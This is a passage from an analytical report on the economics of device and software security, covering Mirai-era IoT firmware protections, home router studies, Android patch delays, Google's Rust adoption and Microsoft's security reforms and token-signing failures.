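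Some of the infected devices came from large companies that could have afforded to give each device its own password. The researchers could identify the type or maker in only about a third of the device responses they collected, but Dahua, Huawei, ZTE and Cisco were among the makers they identified most often.

Infected devices could be fixed where somebody had access to them. The November peak came from a Mirai variant that exploited a flaw in the remote management of home routers, many of them in Europe. Deutsche Telekom could update its customers' routers automatically and fixed them soon after the attack. In Colombia, the number of infected devices on Telefónica's network fell by 98.5% between September and February, which suggests the company intervened.

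### Fifteen years of missing protections

*A large scale analysis of the security of embedded firmwares* (Costin, Zaddach and colleagues, 2014) was the first public large-scale study of firmware. It covered about 32,000 images, each a complete copy of a device's software. Later groups used the same approach to ask whether devices were improving.

The Cyber Independent Testing Lab, an American non-profit, checked more than 6,000 firmware images from 18 makers to see whether the makers had turned on protections that come free with the standard tools for building programs. It presented the results in a 2019 conference talk, *Ground Truth*. Over the life of a product, makers removed these protections more often than they added them, and no major maker applied even the most basic protections to all of its programs. Images for newer types of processor tended to have more protection.

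The Lab extended the survey that August. It covered 22 makers, 1,294 products and 3.3 million program files, with dates from 2003 to 2019 (Schneier, *Measuring the Security of IoT Devices*). Sarah Zatko, the Lab's chief scientist, said that no maker or product line had consistently improved (TechRadar, *Firmware security has barely improved over last decade*).

Yu and colleagues went further by comparing devices with Debian, a version of Linux for ordinary computers. They collected 18,020 firmware images and could open 10,685, which contained nearly 3 million program files. They looked for protections that make memory errors, such as buffer overflows, harder to exploit but don't remove them.

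| Protection | What it does | Devices | Debian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | Stops the program if an overflow has changed a secret value | 29.7% | 85.3% |
| Non-executable stack | Keeps data in one area of memory from running as code | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| Position-independent code | Lets the system load the program at an unpredictable address | 11.6% | 94.0% |
| Relocation read-only | Locks the table that the program uses to find functions | 18.3% | 98.1% |
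| Fortify Source | Adds size checks to risky copying functions | 22.5% | 55.6% |

Most makers did worse than the averages. Synology and QNAP, which sell network storage devices, supplied more than half of the program files, and only 3.3% of the remaining files had stack canaries. AVM, the German maker of Fritz!Box routers, used canaries in 81.5% of its files, while 11 other makers didn't use them at all.

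Use of the non-executable stack rose from almost nothing before 2010 to nearly 100% by 2021, largely because newer versions of Linux supported it better. The other four protections showed no clear improvement. The researchers also compared the earliest and latest firmware of 699 products and found that canaries had become more common in 83 and less common in 121. Protection of the Linux kernel improved as makers moved to newer versions, but from a very low level. Only 159 of 2,831 kernels had the most common protection.

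This agrees with the Lab's results, but the two studies are not independent because Zatko worked on both. Detecting protections in finished programs is also less certain than the percentages make it seem. For example, Yu and colleagues found Fortify Source in fewer than 0.1% of AVM's files, but a German team found it widely used in most AVM routers.

These protections would not have stopped Mirai, because it logged in with a valid password and didn't need a memory error. A maker could score well on all five protections and still ship every camera with the same easily guessed password, such as 123456.

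### Home routers in 2020 and 2022

The German team, at the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, examined two familiar signs of neglect, old software and fixed passwords. *Home Router Security Report 2020* (Weidenbach and vom Dorp, 2020) analysed the latest firmware for every router that seven makers (ASUS, AVM, D-Link, Linksys, Netgear, TP-Link and Zyxel) were promoting and for which they offered firmware downloads. *Home Router Security Report 2022* (vom Dorp and Helmke, 2022) repeated the analysis with seven unnamed makers.

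| | March 2020 | March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Routers | 127 | 122 |
| Average age of latest firmware | 378 days | 230 days |
| Oldest firmware | 1,969 days | 1,050 days |
| No update for over a year | 46 | 27 |
| Built-in passwords found | 50 | 21 |
| Easily guessed passwords found | 16 | 12 |

Makers were issuing updates more often by 2022, and far fewer routers had built-in passwords, perhaps because of a new European specification. But the most dangerous passwords were almost as common as before. Every password the researchers guessed in 2022 was "admin", "root", "password" or "amazon", though they did not test whether an outsider could log in with any of them.

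Recent firmware often contained old software. In 2020, more than a third of the routers ran Linux 2.6.36, which received its last security fix in February 2011, or an older version. In 2022, 93 of the 121 Linux kernels in the sample no longer had official support. A firmware update can add a feature or fix one fault without replacing the old software.

The 2020 report also found an average of almost five private keys in each firmware image. A device uses such a key to prove its identity, so anyone who downloads the firmware can copy the key and impersonate the device. AVM was the only maker that published no private keys, and it did best on most of the other measures. ASUS was the only one with no built-in passwords. By 2022, five of the seven makers had updated at least half of their routers in roughly the previous four months, while the typical router from the other two had gone more than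 500 days without an update.

Some of the improvement may not be real, because makers could have removed neglected models from their websites between the two reports. The samples also leave out routers that internet providers supply. One maker complained that this excluded more than half of the German market. It also said that at least 84% of the kernel vulnerabilities attributed to its routers were false alarms, a claim the researchers could not check.

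### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Nine years after Mirai, its descendants were setting records for the size of attacks. Aisuru, which researchers identified in 2024, takes over routers and video recorders. Its operators keep looking for new firmware flaws, so changing the default password is no longer enough. Kimwolf, a variant for Android devices, appeared in October 2025. It gets into home networks through residential proxies, services that send other people's traffic through household connections. Once inside, it looks for devices with an open Android Debug Bridge, a tool developers use to control a device from a computer.

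On 19 March 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted the servers controlling both botnets. Censys reports that only 9% of Aisuru's known servers stayed active, but within four months the number of known servers was more than double its level before the disruption. That count comes from a public database that anyone can contribute to, so it shows the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

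Nokia, which took part in the operation, found that Kimwolf had split into more than 20 competing botnets. The number of devices taking part in attacks each day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million. The police action had removed servers, which criminals can replace, but left the vulnerable devices in people's homes. Mirai's peak of 600,000 is not directly comparable, because it is a count of devices scanning at a given moment.

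### Was there a race?

The poor security of these devices is well documented, but a product race is only one possible cause, and low prices may matter more. Yu and colleagues ran standard speed tests on a small computer and found that the five protections together made programs 10.9% slower and 17.3% larger, so a maker might need a faster chip or more storage. But cost can't explain everything. The non-executable stack added no measurable overhead, yet about a quarter of the files lacked it, partly because of a limitation in how Linux worked on one family of processors. Low prices don't rule out updates either, since vom Dorp and Helmke found a router on sale for less than €30 whose maker had updated it six days before they collected their data.

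Lack of skill is a weaker explanation, because most of the protections need only a setting in the tool that builds the program. According to Computerworld's *IoT vendors ignore basic security best practices, research finds* (2019), the Lab thought makers were "just not bothering". Some small companies may not know about the settings, but it is hard to believe that the largest ones don't. When a later version of a product loses a protection that an earlier one had, the most likely reason is that nobody was checking.

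The evidence for inherited code is much stronger. Only 8.9% of the program files that Yu and colleagues collected were distinct, so the average file appeared about 11 times. Some appeared in products from ten different suppliers. Files shared between suppliers had fewer of most protections, and a maker that receives only the finished program can't add them. Makers also used versions of Buildroot, a popular program for assembling a device's software, that were on average five years out of date. Buildroot did not fully support stack canaries until 2013, eight years after they became available. The makers' Linux kernel versions were also more than five years old on average when they were built into devices' software.

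Some inherited programs are even older. Boa, a small web server, has had no developers since 2005, but in July 2026 Censys still found it on more than 500,000 machines, including over 82,000 with cameras. About 19,900 of them also had a certificate from the chip company Realtek, which fits Microsoft's earlier finding that chip makers' kits spread the program.

One router maker told vom Dorp and Helmke that the version of Linux it could use ultimately depended on the chip maker's kit. They replied that this only moves the problem to the supplier. Router makers still choose their suppliers, and some used much newer kernels than others in the same market.

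The lack of an update channel explains why flaws last, but not why makers ship them. Deutsche Telekom's quick repair shows how valuable automatic updates can be, yet many makers that could deliver new firmware used it to send out the same unprotected programs. For each of the five protections, more than 99.5% of the program files that Yu and colleagues followed between firmware versions neither gained nor lost it.

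A race could explain some of this, since reusing a chip maker's software gets a product into shops sooner. It might also affect the choice of chip. In 2022, 37 router images made almost no use of the non-executable stack, perhaps because their processors didn't support it. A device maker told the researchers that it had to weigh security features against a chip's speed, connections, power use and availability. Vom Dorp and Helmke also raise the possibility that new communication technology reaches some types of chip before others, in which case a maker in a hurry to sell the latest kind of router could end up with a less secure processor.

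Makers that skipped a protection to meet a launch deadline could have added it in the next version, but few did, so haste is a poor explanation. Price competition fits better, because updating an old model costs money and brings in no new sales. A maker with no competitors might also leave the protection out if its customers couldn't tell the difference.

Software from outside the market might help to separate these causes. OpenWrt is a free operating system for routers, maintained largely by volunteers who are not racing to release it before a competitor. Yu and colleagues found no sign of four of the five protections in any of its 191,200 program files, which would suggest that protections can be missing even without a race. But finding none in so many files could also be a detection error, and only about 2,900 of the files were distinct.

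None of these studies compares makers under strong competitive pressure with makers under weak pressure. They record the maker, the model and often the date, but not profit margins, the number of rivals or how long development took. AVM may have done better because it faced less pressure on price, because its managers cared more about security, or because it wrote more of its own software. Yu and colleagues have published their dataset, so other researchers could add historical prices and the dates of rival launches, then check whether products released just after a competitor's had fewer protections.

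## Mobile phones: slow updates and what platform owners changed

Phone makers, like router makers, earn most of their money from a device when they sell it, so every later update is a cost. But nearly all smartphones run an operating system from Apple or Google, and both companies keep earning money after the sale through their app stores and, in Google's case, advertising. This has given Google a reason to improve updates even where handset makers had little reason to.

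### Two routes for a security fix

Apple designs the iPhone and writes its operating system, iOS, so it can send a fix straight to customers. Google lets other manufacturers use Android, so a fix usually passes through four companies before customers get it. Google publishes the corrected code, chip makers such as Qualcomm update their drivers, the handset maker combines both with its own changes, and the mobile carrier may test the result.

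Handset makers have to repeat this work many times. Acar, Tuncay and colleagues (2024), in *50 Shades of Support*, counted 402 Samsung devices used in 97 countries and on 109 carriers. They estimated that covering every combination would take about 20,000 variations of each update.

Some fixes are already old when they enter this chain. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (Farhang, Kirdan and colleagues, 2019) examined 2,470 flaws that Google had patched in Android. When Qualcomm or the Linux developers had already fixed a flaw in their own code, the fix took more than 300 days on average to appear in Google's list of patches.

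In May 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered eight manufacturers, including Apple, Google and Samsung, to explain how they handled updates. Its 2018 report found that the length of support varied widely, even among phones that cost the same or came from the same company, and that some phones never got an update. *FTC's Report on Mobile-Device-Security-Update Practices* (2018), a summary by the law firm Orrick, reports that makers decided on support case by case, considering a phone's age, popularity and price. Most kept no regular records of their updates, so they couldn't easily learn why some were slow.

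Makers tended to favour new, expensive and popular phones when issuing updates, according to Inside Privacy's account of the report. This is consistent with makers competing mainly through new models, but it also fits the argument in *Sell First, Fix Later*, because a patch for a popular phone costs less per customer.

### Exposure before 2015

For *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (2015), Thomas, Beresford and Rice collected data from 20,400 Android devices whose owners had installed a research app. Between July 2011 and July 2015, an average of 87.7% of devices were exposed to at least one of 11 critical flaws. The average device received 1.26 updates a year.

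To help buyers compare makers, Thomas and colleagues devised a score out of 10:

score = 4f + 3u + 6/(1 + eᵐ)

Here *f* is the share of devices free of known critical flaws, *u* is the share running the newest version of Android that their maker had shipped on any device, and *m* is the average number of known flaws that the maker had not yet fixed on any device. Android as a whole scored

4 × 0.123 + 3 × 0.052 + 6/(1 + e⁰·⁵³) ≈ 0.49 + 0.16 + 2.22 = 2.87.

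The low value of *m*, about half a flaw, means that at least one phone usually had the fix. Most of the others had not yet received it.

LG had the highest score of any maker, at 3.97, followed by Motorola at 3.07 and Samsung at 2.75. Walton, a small maker, scored 0.27. Google's Nexus phones, which other companies built but Google updated directly, scored 5.17. Samsung made both the Galaxy Nexus, which scored 4.71, and the Galaxy S III, which scored 0.58. The same company's hardware could therefore get good or bad support depending on who supplied the updates. The Galaxy Nexus was also easier to update because it ran Android without Samsung's modifications.

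Thomas and colleagues concluded that manufacturers, rather than users, were the bottleneck in Android updates. A new version took 350 days to reach half of all Android devices, but once it had appeared on one phone of a given model, half the phones of that model had it within 30 days. They compared the market to Akerlof's market for lemons, because manufacturers know whether they will issue updates and buyers don't. Their evidence is weaker on how much of the delay came from chip makers, who also do their work before the first phone gets an update. Google, which had an interest in the answer, partly funded the research.

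### Monthly patches after Stagefright

In July 2015 researchers announced serious flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that plays audio and video. An attacker could exploit them with a malicious video file, sent for example by text message. The next month Google began publishing a monthly bulletin of Android flaws and their patches. Samsung started its own bulletins in October 2015 and LG in May 2016, according to Farhang and colleagues.

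A regular bulletin gives makers a schedule and lets customers see how far behind a phone is. Attackers can also learn from it which flaws to look for in phones that don't have the patches yet. Arora and colleagues found that this kind of danger made software vendors patch faster.

The response from phone makers was less clear. *Deploying Android Security Updates* (Jones, Yen and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,867 update announcements by the four largest US carriers, covering 274 phone and tablet models from 25 makers. Makers and carriers took a median of 24 days to release an update after a security bulletin. This delay barely changed between August 2015 and December 2019. Attackers usually have an exploit within two weeks of disclosure. Phones then took a median of 11 more days to install the update, largely because companies release updates to customers in batches.

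The 24-day figure understates the wait for a fix, because the average model received only 35% of the monthly updates. If Google publishes a fix on 1 January and a phone's next update is the March one, which arrives 24 days after the March bulletin, the owner waits 83 days for the fix.

Still, 35% of 12 monthly bulletins is about four updates a year, compared with 1.26 in the earlier Cambridge data. Part of that increase may come from differences between the samples, since Jones and colleagues studied models that large US carriers supported, while the Cambridge app had users around the world. The bulletins probably made updates more frequent without making each one arrive faster.

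A phone can also display a recent patch date without containing all the patches. Lell and Nohl (2018), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for 164 important patches in phone software. They compiled Android's code with and without each patch, using many compiler settings, and checked which result matched the program on the phone. Their study at the German company SRLabs covered more than 1,200 phones, according to TechSpot.

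On average, phones from Google, Sony and Samsung were missing no more than one of the patches their makers claimed to have installed, while those from TCL and ZTE were missing more than four. Phones with MediaTek chips were missing an average of 9.7, compared with 1.1 for phones with Qualcomm chips. This could be because chip makers failed to pass patches on, or because MediaTek's chips were common in cheap phones, whose makers may have spent less on updates.

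Two months later the company admitted that these first results had exaggerated the problem. Schlabs (2018) explains in *The Android ecosystem contains a hidden patch gap* that some tests had counted a patch as missing when the maker had only modified it, and that the averages had included unofficial software built by hobbyists. A follow-up with better tests, *The Android patch ecosystem* (Schlabs and Lell, 2020), found that missing patches fell from 0.7 per version of a phone's software in 2018 to less than 0.3 in 2019. Publicity may have contributed, since makers had used the company's results to find their mistakes.

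Exposed phones were not often attacked through these flaws. Modern phones have several layers of defence, so an attacker usually needs a chain of flaws to take one over remotely. Schlabs reports that criminals mostly tricked people into installing malicious apps instead, and that hardly any were breaking into Android phones through software flaws in 2017. Governments and other well-funded attackers did use such flaws.

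### Treble and updates through the app store

Google next tried to reduce the work each update required. Before 2017, a new version of Android could require new drivers from the chip maker. Project Treble, which began with Android 8 that year, put a stable interface between Android and the chip maker's code, so a handset maker could update one without rebuilding the other.

Jones and colleagues found that phones with Treble received security updates after an average of 19 days, compared with 26 for phones without it. The Treble phones were newer, but age alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because it was almost unrelated to delay in these data. Manufacturers that adopted Treble early may also have cared more about updates, which could explain the difference. Getting updates seven days sooner also does little for a phone that skips two out of three of them.

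Project Mainline, introduced with Android 10 in 2019, goes further by letting Google update some parts of Android through its app store, without involving the handset maker or carrier. When Acar and colleagues did their study, Mainline covered 25 components. Fixes for chip drivers, and for any other part of Android outside those components, still have to go through the older update process.

Mainline should therefore reduce patch time most for the flaws it covers, but the studies did not measure this. Jones and colleagues could not detect Mainline updates because these don't change the version number a phone reports. They found that only 11% of the active devices in their 2019 sample supported Mainline, and that 87% of those were Google's own Pixels. People with older phones could benefit only once the phone's maker supplied Android 10 or they bought a new phone.

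### The supply chain and the makers' choices

If the length of the supply chain were the whole explanation, phones from one maker should wait about equally long. Samsung's don't. The company puts its devices on monthly, quarterly or twice-yearly update schedules. Most start with monthly updates and move to less frequent ones as they age, though cheaper models may never get the monthly schedule. Acar and colleagues compared the three using official records:

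| Samsung's schedule | Updates received, on average | Typical days between updates | Average delay after Google's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 33 | 30 | 25 days |
| Quarterly | 9 | 53 | 42 days |
| Twice-yearly | 4 | 91 | 62 days |

Samsung took more than twice as long to update the phones it considered least important, even though it was working with the same kinds of partners. Some of the extra delay comes from the update schedule, since a fix can miss one update and wait for the next, but Samsung chooses the schedule. Jones and colleagues had found that older phones got fewer updates but did not wait longer for each one. Their data came from US carriers, whereas Acar and colleagues covered 599 devices worldwide, including many cheap ones.

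Carriers cause some of the delay. Among models that all four large US carriers sold, Motorola phones received updates after a median of 10 days on T-Mobile and 37 on AT&T. But in the worldwide data, Samsung phones on the monthly schedule received updates after 29 days if they were tied to a carrier, only three days later than those that weren't, though fast and slow carriers may partly offset each other in that average. In the US data, Samsung's carrier-locked phones received updates four days sooner than unlocked ones.

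Location also mattered. Samsung phones on the monthly schedule received 39 updates in Luxembourg, with a delay of 21 days, but only 15 in Jamaica, with a delay of 52 days. Slower testing by Jamaican carriers could explain part of the difference, but Samsung may also have put less effort into a small market.

Google's Pixel phones received every monthly update without delay. They avoid most of the supply chain, but Google also had only 20 Pixel models in the data, compared with Samsung's 275. Nokia's phones suggest that the number of models and the amount of customisation matter a great deal. Nokia depended on Google for Android, as Samsung did, yet Schlabs and Lell found that it patched exceptionally fast. They attribute this to its small range of phones and nearly unmodified Android.

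Competition may slow updates indirectly. Makers release many models to cover every price and customise Android to set their phones apart, and both choices create more software to patch. This could happen even if no one rushes a phone to market.

Apple competes with Android makers for many of the same customers, so competition doesn't force every company to support its phones badly. But Apple sells a small range of phones at high prices and keeps earning money from its customers for years, which makes updates cheaper and more valuable to it. Apple's control of both hardware and software also doesn't prove that iPhones are safer. In the slides for their 2015 paper, Thomas and colleagues treated the claim that Apple's model is more secure as only a hypothesis.

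These studies provide good evidence that commercial priorities affect updates and that a long supply chain adds delay. But they can't separate the effect of competition from a maker's ordinary wish to save money, because none of them compared makers that had many rivals with makers that had few.

### Competing on years of support

For most of Android's history, phone makers rarely said how long they would support a device, so buyers could hardly compare support periods. In 2018 the FTC recommended that makers announce minimum support periods. Google was already promising at least three years of security updates for its Pixel phones.

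Phone makers began competing openly over the length of support in 2021. That February, Samsung promised at least four years of security updates for many of its phones. Google offered five years with the Pixel 6 in October, and Samsung matched that for its leading models in February 2022. In October 2023 Google promised seven years for the Pixel 8, and Samsung did the same for the Galaxy S24 three months later. The companies made all of these promises before the European Union's legal minimum took effect.

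Here competition improves something that buyers normally can't judge. Phone owners still can't tell whether a particular patch works, but they can compare a promise of seven years of updates with a promise of four. Competition does less to improve qualities that the advertised number of years doesn't cover, such as how quickly patches arrive.

Extra years of updates could reduce exposure considerably. Acar and colleagues estimate that a phone accumulates an average of 382 known, unpatched flaws in the two years after its updates stop, about 50 of them critical. They assumed that a phone has every flaw listed for its chip or its version of Android, which probably makes the estimate too high.

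Phone makers also don't always keep their update promises. In 2023 Samsung listed the Galaxy Z Fold3 for monthly updates, but four of its US versions had gone almost ten months without one. The researchers counted 142 unpatched flaws in them. The first seven-year promises run until 2030, so it is too early to know how well Google and Samsung will keep them.

Some makers have also become faster. Xiaomi took 163 days to deliver the patches Google published in December 2018, but its average delay fell to 38 days in 2022 and 25 in 2023. Treble, pressure from customers and better organisation could all have contributed. Even so, the Xiaomi devices in the study had received an average of only three security updates each.

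### Memory-safe code and development speed

Google also tried to reduce the number of patches that phones need. Much of Android is written in C and C++, which allow memory errors such as buffer overflows. Google has left most of the old code in place and uses another language, Rust, mainly for new code. Rust's compiler prevents most of these errors by rejecting code that it can't verify as safe.

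By Google's figures, memory-safety flaws made up about 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and less than 20% in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the share did not fall only because other kinds of flaws increased. Rust may not account for the whole decline, since Google also wrote more code in Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe as well, and improved its testing.

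*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), a post on Google's security blog, compares Rust with C and C++ more directly. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++.

A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain. The Rust code is also younger, so the honeymoon that Clark and colleagues described would make it look safer than it is. But neither problem probably explains a several-thousand-fold difference.

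The one flaw was in a library for reading images, in a section marked "unsafe", where Rust lets programmers do things that the compiler can't fully check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such sections. Another Android defence, which surrounds some blocks of memory with forbidden areas, would have turned an attack into a crash.

The same post has the most direct evidence on whether safer code slows a company down. Google compared changes of similar size by its own Android developers, many of whom use both languages:

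| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Revisions before approval | About 20% fewer |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Medium and large changes later undone | About a quarter as many |

If a team had to undo 40 of every 1,000 C++ changes, it would undo about 10 of every 1,000 Rust changes. Undoing fewer changes saves time, because undoing one can delay other teams and force them to rebuild and retest their work.

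These are Google's own figures on a policy it wants others to adopt, and the company did not assign tasks to languages at random. Developers may use Rust for new, self-contained components and C++ for difficult repairs to old ones, which would make Rust look faster. The comparison also leaves out the cost of training people and preparing Android to use a second language. A small firm might not recover that cost in the few months before a launch, even if Google did over several years.

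The figures also predate the large AI searches of 2026. Android still contains a lot of old C and C++, so a search like Mozilla's could raise its count of memory-safety flaws again, even if new code keeps getting safer.

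## Disasters and company reform: Microsoft and Zoom

Google began publishing monthly Android patches within weeks of the Stagefright announcement, which suggests that a public scare can change a company's habits. Microsoft has had several such scares since 2001, and its response is unusually well documented, so we can see whether reform followed, how well it worked and how long it lasted. But we can't tell from one company's history what it would have done without the disasters. Some disasters also lead to little reform, and the companies whose devices Mirai hijacked, for example, made no comparable changes.

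### Code Red and Nimda

In July 2001 Code Red, a worm that copied itself between computers without human help, spread through Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's web server. It exploited a buffer overflow and infected more than 300,000 computers, according to eWeek. Nimda followed in September and could also spread by email or through infected websites.

Microsoft had already fixed the IIS flaws that both worms used. The security centre CERT/CC (2001) directed Nimda's victims to a single patch that covered all of these flaws. Much of the damage therefore occurred because customers had not installed patches, but the consulting firm Gartner blamed the product. Its analyst John Pescatore noted that IIS patches arrived "almost weekly" and advised companies hit by both worms to look at alternatives such as Apache immediately, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001).

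Gartner seldom told clients to avoid a particular program, as it did with IIS. eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS* reports that one insurer had begun charging IIS users up to 15% more that summer, a decision it made before Code Red. Microsoft first replied that IIS was as secure as comparable products, according to LinuxSecurity's *Microsoft stands by IIS despite Gartner recommendation*. But by early October, its Windows division had held internal reviews and conference calls with important customers, Cherry (2001) reported in *Get Secure, Stay Secure*.

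### Gates's memo and the halt in development

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates told all Microsoft employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with a new feature. He warned that customers would otherwise be unwilling or unable to use the company's other work. This was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, thought it was more likely to succeed than the earlier two because it came from the top of the company.

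Gates had cited a change to the email program Outlook as a good example, but The Register replied that it had taken years of public humiliation to get that simple change.

The memo had a visible effect. A slide in USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): "Trustworthy Computing"*, citing the New York Times, says that 7,000 programmers were to stop development in February for security training. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) reports that work on Windows Server 2003 "all but ground to a halt". Developers also searched existing code for flaws. Microsoft released Windows Server 2003 in April 2003.

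### Blaster and Windows XP Service Pack 2

The review missed at least one serious flaw. In August 2003 the Blaster worm began spreading through a Windows service that lets programs on different computers call each other. The flaw was in the newly reviewed Windows Server 2003 as well as Windows 2000 and XP. Microsoft had released a patch 26 days before the worm appeared, but many people had not installed it. The company later estimated that Blaster had infected at least 8 million computers.

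Windows XP already contained a firewall that would have blocked the Blaster worm, but Microsoft had shipped it switched off. Service Pack 2, released in August 2004, switched the firewall on and limited ActiveX. It also restricted outside access to the service that Blaster had attacked and added checks that made buffer overflows harder to exploit. Microsoft moved engineers from the next version of Windows to finish the update.

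Updating existing computers mattered because new versions of Windows spread slowly. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that systems developed under the new policy would take several years to make up even half of Windows servers, and longer for personal computers. A company can therefore reform its development process while most of its customers still depend on its older software.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

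In July 2004 Microsoft turned its emergency measures into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, who helped to run it, describe what each product team has to do:

| Stage | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Work with an adviser from the central security team to set security goals and conditions for release |
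| Design | Identify the parts that security depends on, list the ways an attacker could reach the program, and model the threats |
| Implementation | Follow coding standards, scan the code with automatic tools, use fuzzing and review code by hand |
| Verification | Hold a "security push" during beta testing, with more tests and a review of old code as well as new |
| Release | Undergo a Final Security Review by the central team |
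| Support | Fix reported flaws, work out why the process missed them and look for similar ones |

The central team considered threat modelling the most valuable part, in which developers list what the program must protect, how someone could reach it, what could go wrong and how to prevent it. For a web server that holds private files, one danger is a request too long for the memory set aside for it. The developers would add a length check, and testers would send overlong requests to see whether it worked.

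The final review takes place two to six months before the software is finished. The code must be stable by then, with few changes expected apart from security fixes. This makes it hard to add a product late in development to pre-empt a rival, as Netscape did with Netcaster. If the reviewers find a pattern of flaws, the team is supposed to go back to the stage that should have prevented them.

Lipner and Howard report that the process was becoming mandatory for software that connects to a network, handles personal data or is likely to be used in organisations. They thought its benefits outweighed its costs, but gave no figures for either. Some product teams complained that the early version was too focused on Windows, according to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022).

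### Did the software improve?

Microsoft measured its progress by counting security bulletins, the notices it publishes with its patches. Microsoft reported the figures below for Windows, and Gates gave those for SQL Server, its database program, in an email to customers in March 2004.

| Software | Before | After | Period compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server, then Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 | First 320 days on the market |
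| SQL Server 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 | 15 months on each side |

The Windows count, which includes only bulletins rated critical or important, fell by 78%. Lipner and Howard counted one bulletin in two years for the new web server, IIS 6, and it concerned a component not installed by default.

These falls are large, but Microsoft produced the counts itself. It had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, so it rated the Windows 2000 bulletins afterwards. One bulletin can also cover many flaws. In October 2003, partway through the period for Windows Server 2003, Microsoft began releasing most bulletins monthly, which made it easier to combine repairs. One bulletin in April 2004 fixed 14 flaws.

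eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives a different comparison, with 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003. That is a fall of 61%, which is still substantial but shows how much the result depends on the period and the kinds of bulletin counted.

Another weakness of the SQL Server comparison is that it follows one product over time, so researchers may have found the easier flaws before the service pack came out. The Windows comparison avoids this problem by covering two products at the same stage of their lives. But Windows Server 2003 also had fewer features switched on, which could have lowered the severity of its flaws without making the code any better. That still helps users, because an attacker usually can't exploit a feature that isn't running.

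Lipner and Howard considered the results encouraging but said it was too early to make conclusive claims. The IIS figure is probably the strongest evidence of improvement, because the product's bad reputation gave attackers and researchers good reason to keep examining it. The figure can't show whether the training, the code review or the safer defaults contributed most.

### Forced to reform, or able to afford it?

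One explanation is that the worms forced Microsoft to reform. The company already had plenty of money in 2000, but it did not stop development until after Code Red and Nimda. In his memo, Gates also gave the fear of losing customers' trust as a reason to act.

The other explanation is that Microsoft could stop because it was dominant. According to Microsoft's *When It Comes to Protection from Vulnerabilities, Process Trumps "Many Eyes"*, the company spent more than $200 million training over 13,000 Windows employees. That was less than 1% of its revenue of roughly $28 billion in the 2002 financial year. Companies that ran Windows were also unlikely to switch just because the next server version was a few months late. A small firm in a close race could have lost its market in that time.

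The two explanations are compatible, since the worms can explain the timing and Microsoft's wealth the scale. But Microsoft was dominant in only some of its markets. It redesigned its web server, IIS, which had serious rivals, including two that Gartner named. Meanwhile, it went five years without releasing a successor to Internet Explorer 6, which had almost no rivals. This suggests that a disaster changes a company more when its customers can leave.

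The comparison is imperfect because the memo covered both products and Service Pack 2 also improved the browser. Microsoft also sold Windows servers to businesses but gave the browser away.

### The cloud and a flaw left open

Gates's rule lost force over time. Former members of Microsoft's security response team told ProPublica that product divisions listened to them more after the memo, but that their influence later faded. By 2014 the company was trying to catch up with Amazon in cloud computing, the business of renting out computers and programs over the internet. One former team member described Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, as a "constant race for features and functionality", in which people were promoted for new products, not for fixing security bugs.

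ProPublica's investigation, published in June 2024, centres on Andrew Harris, who worked at Microsoft from 2014 to 2020. Harris found a weakness in a program that runs on a customer's server and lets employees reach their office and cloud programs with a single login. The server signs a digital pass, called a token, for each employee. An intruder who took over the server could copy its signing key and forge tokens for anyone that the cloud service would accept as genuine.

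Harris proposed telling customers to switch off the single login until Microsoft had a permanent solution. According to Harris, a product manager objected that a warning would alert attackers, and that the change would stop government employees from using their smart cards to log in to the cloud. The manager also said the proposal could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a multibillion-dollar cloud contract from the Pentagon. The single login gave Microsoft an advantage over a competitor, Okta, whose users had to sign in twice. Harris recalled hearing that the choice was "a business decision, not a technical one".

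The security company CyberArk published the technique in 2017. Russian hackers later used it in the SolarWinds campaign, which reached several US government agencies and came to light in December 2020. Microsoft then advised customers to switch off the single login, as Harris had proposed three years earlier.

This is more direct evidence about competition than anything in the Netscape case, because a participant describes managers weighing a known weakness against a contract and a rival. Long after Microsoft had released the product, the race affected whether it warned its customers. The pressure came from a market where Microsoft was behind, even though millions of people already used its login software.

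The account depends heavily on Harris's memory of private conversations, and Harris now works for a competitor. Three former colleagues remembered Harris complaining at the time, which supports the account but doesn't confirm the managers' exact words. Microsoft did not dispute the findings, but said that its assessment had matched the industry consensus. CyberArk gave that claim some support, saying that researchers from other companies had also dismissed the problem. Microsoft's president told the Senate that attackers had used the technique in only 15% (nine) of the 60 cases the company had identified by early 2021.

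### The 2023 email breach

In May 2023 a hacking group linked to China began reading email held in Microsoft's cloud. The group got into accounts at 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The most thorough source on the intrusion is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, the US government panel that had earlier examined Log4Shell.

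The hackers forged tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced such keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether after the procedure contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm to warn staff that a key was too old.

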